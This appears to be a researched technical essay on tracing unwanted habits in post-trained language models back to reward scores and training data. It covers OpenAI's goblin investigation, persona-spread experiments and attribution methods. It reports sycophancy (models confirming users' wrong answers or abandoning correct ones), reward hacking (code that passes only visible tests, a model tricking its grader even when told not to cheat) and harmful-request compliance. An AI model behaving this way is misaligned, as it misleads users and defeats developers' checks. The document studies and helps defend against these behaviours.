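In Meta's experiment, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the predicted heart score and the change in real hearts during A/B tests, across ten earlier models that had not trained on hearts. They then tested the three trained versions on users, with at least a million prompts each. Hearts rose by 9.7% when the heart score had a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. A developer who chose by hearts in the A/B test would therefore have picked the version that lost the most helpfulness. Han and colleagues considered the 0.1 version the better balance.

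The number of users who return is not an independent check either. In Meta's data, users whose first-day share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. HH also brought users back more often. Users may return because a chatbot is useful or because they enjoy the praise, and the count includes both.

An A/B test can still help if it measures an outcome that doesn't depend on users' approval, such as whether suggested code ran or whether a customer's problem came back. With users' permission, the developer can also give a sample of the conversations to raters who did not write the prompts and don't know which model answered. These raters have less reason to enjoy praise meant for the users, so a gap between their ratings and the users' would be a warning before the full release.

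## Tracing a behaviour back to one score

Pre-release tests cover only the behaviours someone thought to test for. If an unexpected habit appears later, the developer has to trace it back to the score that rewarded it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a search and explains why several of the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

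### How OpenAI found the goblin reward

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model's tone was oddly familiar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

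GPT-5.4 brought a larger rise, and OpenAI looked for where the words clustered. They were especially common in responses to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which instructs the model to be a playful, nerdy mentor. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of other responses. The clustering narrowed the search but didn't identify a cause, because an instruction to be playful could produce some of this gap even without a problem in training.

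OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Comparing answers to the same task rules out differences in subject or difficulty as an explanation for the scores. GRPO makes the same comparison within a group.

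This reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present, so it did not explain the goblins in other conversations. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the instruction, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The absolute increases could still be very different. If the words were 78 times as common in Nerdy responses, a rise from 1% to 3% of those responses would correspond to a rise from 0.013% to 0.038% of the others. A developer who looked only at ordinary conversations could easily miss that increase.

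Finally, OpenAI searched the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 and found many that contained the two words. It describes a loop in which training rewards the policy for a playful style, some of the rewarded outputs mention goblins, and fine-tuning on model outputs then strengthens the habit. The investigation also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

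OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex not to talk about goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction.

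### A reward for one personality, a habit in every conversation

A preference score that applies in every environment can push the policy towards flattery in each one, and these effects add up. The Nerdy reward applied in only one condition, but the habit apparently spread to other conversations through the parameters that all tasks share and through reused outputs.

A developer can tell the two situations apart from the training logs. If a general score favours a trait everywhere, the developer will find it favouring that trait in the logs for coding and medical tasks. If the cause is a local reward like the Nerdy one, goblins will be mentioned more often in those tasks even though no score there favours them. The developer has to lower a general score's weight in every environment, but can correct a local reward in one place, along with any data that contains outputs produced under it.

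Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested when a habit spreads in this way. They fine-tuned small models on example answers that all mentioned goblins, using the same system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the conversation) for every example, and then tested the models with other prompts. They repeated the experiment with other habits, including sycophancy (here, confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem) and reward hacking (writing code that passes only the visible tests). The table shows how often each habit appeared under prompts not used in training.

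| Habit | Trained with a persona prompt | Trained without a system prompt | Trained without one, then with a persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | 0.4% | 46.4% | 68.0% |
| Sycophancy | 46.1% | 52.3% | 70.8% |
| Reward hacking | 27.0% | 64.5% | 71.0% |

When a model learned to mention goblins only under a persona, the habit stayed almost entirely within that persona. Once the model had also learned the habit without a system prompt, the same persona training made it more common everywhere. Something similar could have happened at OpenAI. Reused outputs may have brought goblins into ordinary fine-tuning data, and further training on the Nerdy persona could then have made them more common in all conversations. The comparison is only approximate, because these small models copied examples while OpenAI's models responded to a reward.

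Sycophancy spread much more readily than mentions of goblins, though some of it may predate the training. A developer therefore can't assume that a persona's flattery will stay within that persona.

Habits also spread more widely, across 120 fine-tuned models, when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default one. The correlation between how far the prompt moved the model from its default and how confined the habit stayed was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. A bland prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" is close to the default, and when models were trained under it to mention goblins, goblins appeared in 39% to 51% of their answers under other prompts.

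Zhao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems, with a grader that the model could trick by supplying its own empty test function. The training prompt described an expert programmer. The model cheated on 49.8% of problems under that prompt and on 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to cheat.

The proposed remedy is a penalty for any change in the model's answers without a system prompt. In the fine-tuning experiments with the bland prompt, the penalty cut the rate of goblins under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% in one model, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. In the reinforcement learning test, cheating fell to 0.2% or less under every prompt, and the model kept most of its gain in accuracy. Because cheating almost disappeared under the training prompt too, that test doesn't show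 whether the penalty can confine a rewarded style to one persona. The penalty also requires extra answers at each step, and it would work against any change the developer wants everywhere.

When a trait is good, its spread beyond the tasks where it was rewarded can be useful. OpenAI reports in other research that reinforcement learning on beneficial traits improved alignment more broadly.

### How strong the evidence is

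The Nerdy reward's preference for creature words is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that could produce 76.2% is 21, with the reward favouring creature words in 16. If the datasets are independent, a reward with no preference would favour creature words in at least 16 of 21 about 1.3% of the time. The 76.2% figure shows the direction of the preference, but not its size or the reward's weight.

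The matched rise is more ambiguous, because a general score that favoured goblins in every environment would also produce one. OpenAI's comparison of rewards makes that explanation less likely, since only the Nerdy reward stood out.

OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the reward, which would have been the most direct evidence of the reward's effect. It removed the reward and filtered the data together, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. The rise in GPT-5.5 is also hard to attribute. Its fine-tuning data contained the words, but its training began before OpenAI traced the problem to the reward, so the reward may also have acted on it directly. The Nerdy reward very probably contributed to the habit, but it is unknown how much came from the reward and how much from reused outputs.

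The search was also unusually easy because a program can count "goblin" in millions of responses with little compute and few errors. Counting flattery or overconfidence requires people or a judging model to read each answer, and a judge that rates flattery highly may not mark it as a fault. If the Nerdy reward had favoured a slightly overconfident tone, users would have had no odd word to report. The flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update was noticeable mainly because it was so extreme.

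### Why checking environments one at a time fails

A small preference is hard to detect in any single environment. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied a similar case, language models' overuse of words such as "nuanced". Meta's Llama 3.2 used that word 0.6 times per million words before instruction and preference training, and 51.4 times after it. To test whether raters could be responsible, Juzek and Ward showed people 30 pairs of research summaries in which one version had far more of the overused words. People chose that version 52.4% of the time.

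With about 135 ratings per pair, chance alone typically moves the result by 4.3 percentage points, so a preference of 2.4 points would go undetected in most single pairs. Across all 4,039 ratings, chance moves the result by only 0.8 points, so the preference is detectable. Similarly, a reviewer who checks 400 environments separately may find nothing unusual in any of them, even though the pooled comparisons would show a clear bias.

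A pattern can also look harmless until someone compares one dataset with the rest. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that the open model Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a question used elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the model's fine-tuning data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. A programming question that uses "elucidate" is fine on its own, but the model had learned to associate such words with code. Developers build each dataset for its own purpose, and Murray and colleagues point out that the whole collection may go unaudited.

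With a reward like the Nerdy one, the cause of a habit may lie outside the environment where the habit is a nuisance. Inspecting the graders for Codex tasks would not have led OpenAI to a reward for a chat personality. An audit therefore has to follow each score across all the environments that use it and include rewards from environments where nobody has complained.

### Rescoring stored answers

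The cheapest test uses answers that the policy has already written during training. The developer sorts the answers to each prompt by whether they show the trait, then compares the average of each score between the two sets. If the reward is a weighted sum, the differences add up to the trait's total effect on the advantage:

advantage gap = sum over all scores of weight × (average with trait − average without) / σ

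Here σ is the standard deviation of the total reward in the group. Suppose answers that open with a compliment pass the verifier as often as the others, lose 0.02 to a length penalty, and score 0.3 higher on a preference score with a weight of 0.2. The preference score adds 0.06 to their reward, so they gain 0.04 overall. If σ is 0.5, the advantage gap is 0.08. In a saturated group where σ is only 0.05, the gap is ten times larger, at 0.8, so the developer should report saturated groups separately.

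If the training logs contain every score, this test takes little work beyond identifying the trait. Otherwise the developer has to run the graders again on the stored answers. Even with complete logs, the comparison can mislead, because answers with a compliment may also be longer or better organised. Similarly, OpenAI's goblin outputs may have been more playful throughout, and the playfulness may have raised their reward.

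*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to separate a trait's effect on the score from the effects of whatever accompanies it. A language model rewrites an answer to remove the trait, then rewrites the result to put the trait back. The developer compares the scores of the two rewrites and leaves out the original, because the rewriting model tends to make other changes, such as correcting typos. If the original contained both a goblin and a typo, comparing it with a rewrite that had neither would mix up the two effects. Both rewrites have the typo corrected, so it doesn't affect the difference between their scores.

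This requires two rewrites per answer plus the grading. The estimate is unbiased if the unwanted changes are the same whether the rewrite adds or removes the trait, and if their effect on the score is separate from the trait's. Mentions of goblins could break the first condition, since a model that removes a goblin may also make the whole sentence duller.

Rescoring shows which behaviours a score favours, but not whether it favours them strongly enough to have changed the policy. It also misses behaviours that came from fine-tuning data, because the scores in the current run may not favour them.

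### Retraining without the score

To test whether a score caused a habit, the developer can train a smaller model with and without that score, as when testing a new score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a strict version of this comparison, with four runs that use the same data, number of steps, random seed and hardware, and differ only in their rewards. One run gets entirely random rewards. If it changes as much on some measure as a run with real rewards, the plan is to withdraw any claim that the real rewards taught the model something on that measure.

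Comparing one run that includes a score with one that omits it is rarely enough to show that the score caused a behaviour. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used a bonus reward to reinforce a nonsense word that a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave in reply to a made-up trigger. Three runs that differed only in their seed ended with the word in 100%, 40% and 70% of test answers. With that much variation, a 30-point drop after removing a score could easily be chance.

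Removal can still give a clear result when the developer repeats it. In an earlier, closely matched set of runs, Nautiyal left out the answers that had received the bonus and retrained the model. The word's frequency fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in the three runs. Leaving out the same number of other, randomly chosen answers changed nothing.

This method requires at least two training runs for every seed. Its main limitation is that a small model may respond differently from the full one, as Li and colleagues' two models did to the same faulty grader. A small run may also have too few environments or steps for the effect of a weak incentive to build up.

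The choice of starting model can also hide the cause. If OpenAI had removed the Nerdy reward from a model already fine-tuned on goblin-filled outputs, the goblins would probably have persisted, and the reward might have seemed not to be the cause. Four runs would separate the effect of the reward from that of the reused outputs, with the reward present or absent and the outputs filtered or unfiltered.

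### Swapping the grader

A developer can keep the instructions or criteria and switch to a grader from another model family. This can show whether a bias comes from one particular model or from what it was asked to reward. If the new grader doesn't reward the trait, the bias probably came from the old one. If both reward it, the problem may be the criterion. For example, two quite different graders could both reward goblins under a criterion for playful language, because a creature metaphor is a reasonable example of it.

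Rescoring stored answers with a second grader requires only grading. A new training run takes far more compute, but it shows whether the habit fades. For that run, the developer should match the new score's weighted spread to the old one's. Otherwise the habit might fade merely because the new grader has less influence.

A second grader can also have the same bias as the first. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that errors were strongly correlated even among leading models from different companies. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that preference models built on Llama and on Gemma differ systematically in the values they favour, even when they are trained on the same data. A new preference model built on the same base as the old one may therefore keep its bias even if the training data are entirely new.

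### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

Researchers have also tried to identify the individual examples that taught a behaviour. If the behaviour is using a rare word, a keyword search may be enough. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied a behaviour that no particular word identifies. The open model OLMo 2 complied with 7.6% of harmful requests when they came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It learned this from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate preference model.

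Xiao and Aranguri compared the model's internal activations for harmful and harmless answers, then looked for training pairs in which the preferred and rejected answers differed in the same way. Ranking all 378,341 pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a judging model. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining cut the rate to 2.9%, while removing 30,000 random pairs left it at 6.7%. Removing every pair whose preferred answer came from one of four suspect models gave the lowest rate, 1.2%. They did not test the method on reinforcement learning.

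The same method did little against sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OLMo 3 gave up a correct answer when a user objected. DPO raised the rate from 12% to 32%. Yet only 11 of about 260,000 training pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model wrongly giving in. Removing up to 60,000 suspect pairs had only a weak effect.

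Blank and colleagues found the cause when they changed the source of the answers. In about half of the pairs, a large model had written the preferred answer and a small, far less sycophantic model had written the rejected one. Training on those pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers reversed the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. Although no single pair looked sycophantic, training on them together made the policy resemble the large model.

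Tracing a behaviour to individual answers is even less reliable in reinforcement learning. Nautiyal tested methods that compare the update from each answer with an update that would make the planted word more likely. These methods picked out the rewarded answers four to five times as often as chance, but ranking training steps only by the size of their updates worked about as well. The bonus had created large differences in reward within groups, so the methods had mostly found the steps in which the model was learning something. Results for individual answers varied between random seeds, and in one case between samples of answers.

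Nautiyal found a steadier signal by looking only at the updates from tokens that spelled the planted word. Mentions of goblins also appear in specific tokens, but flattery can be spread across a whole answer.
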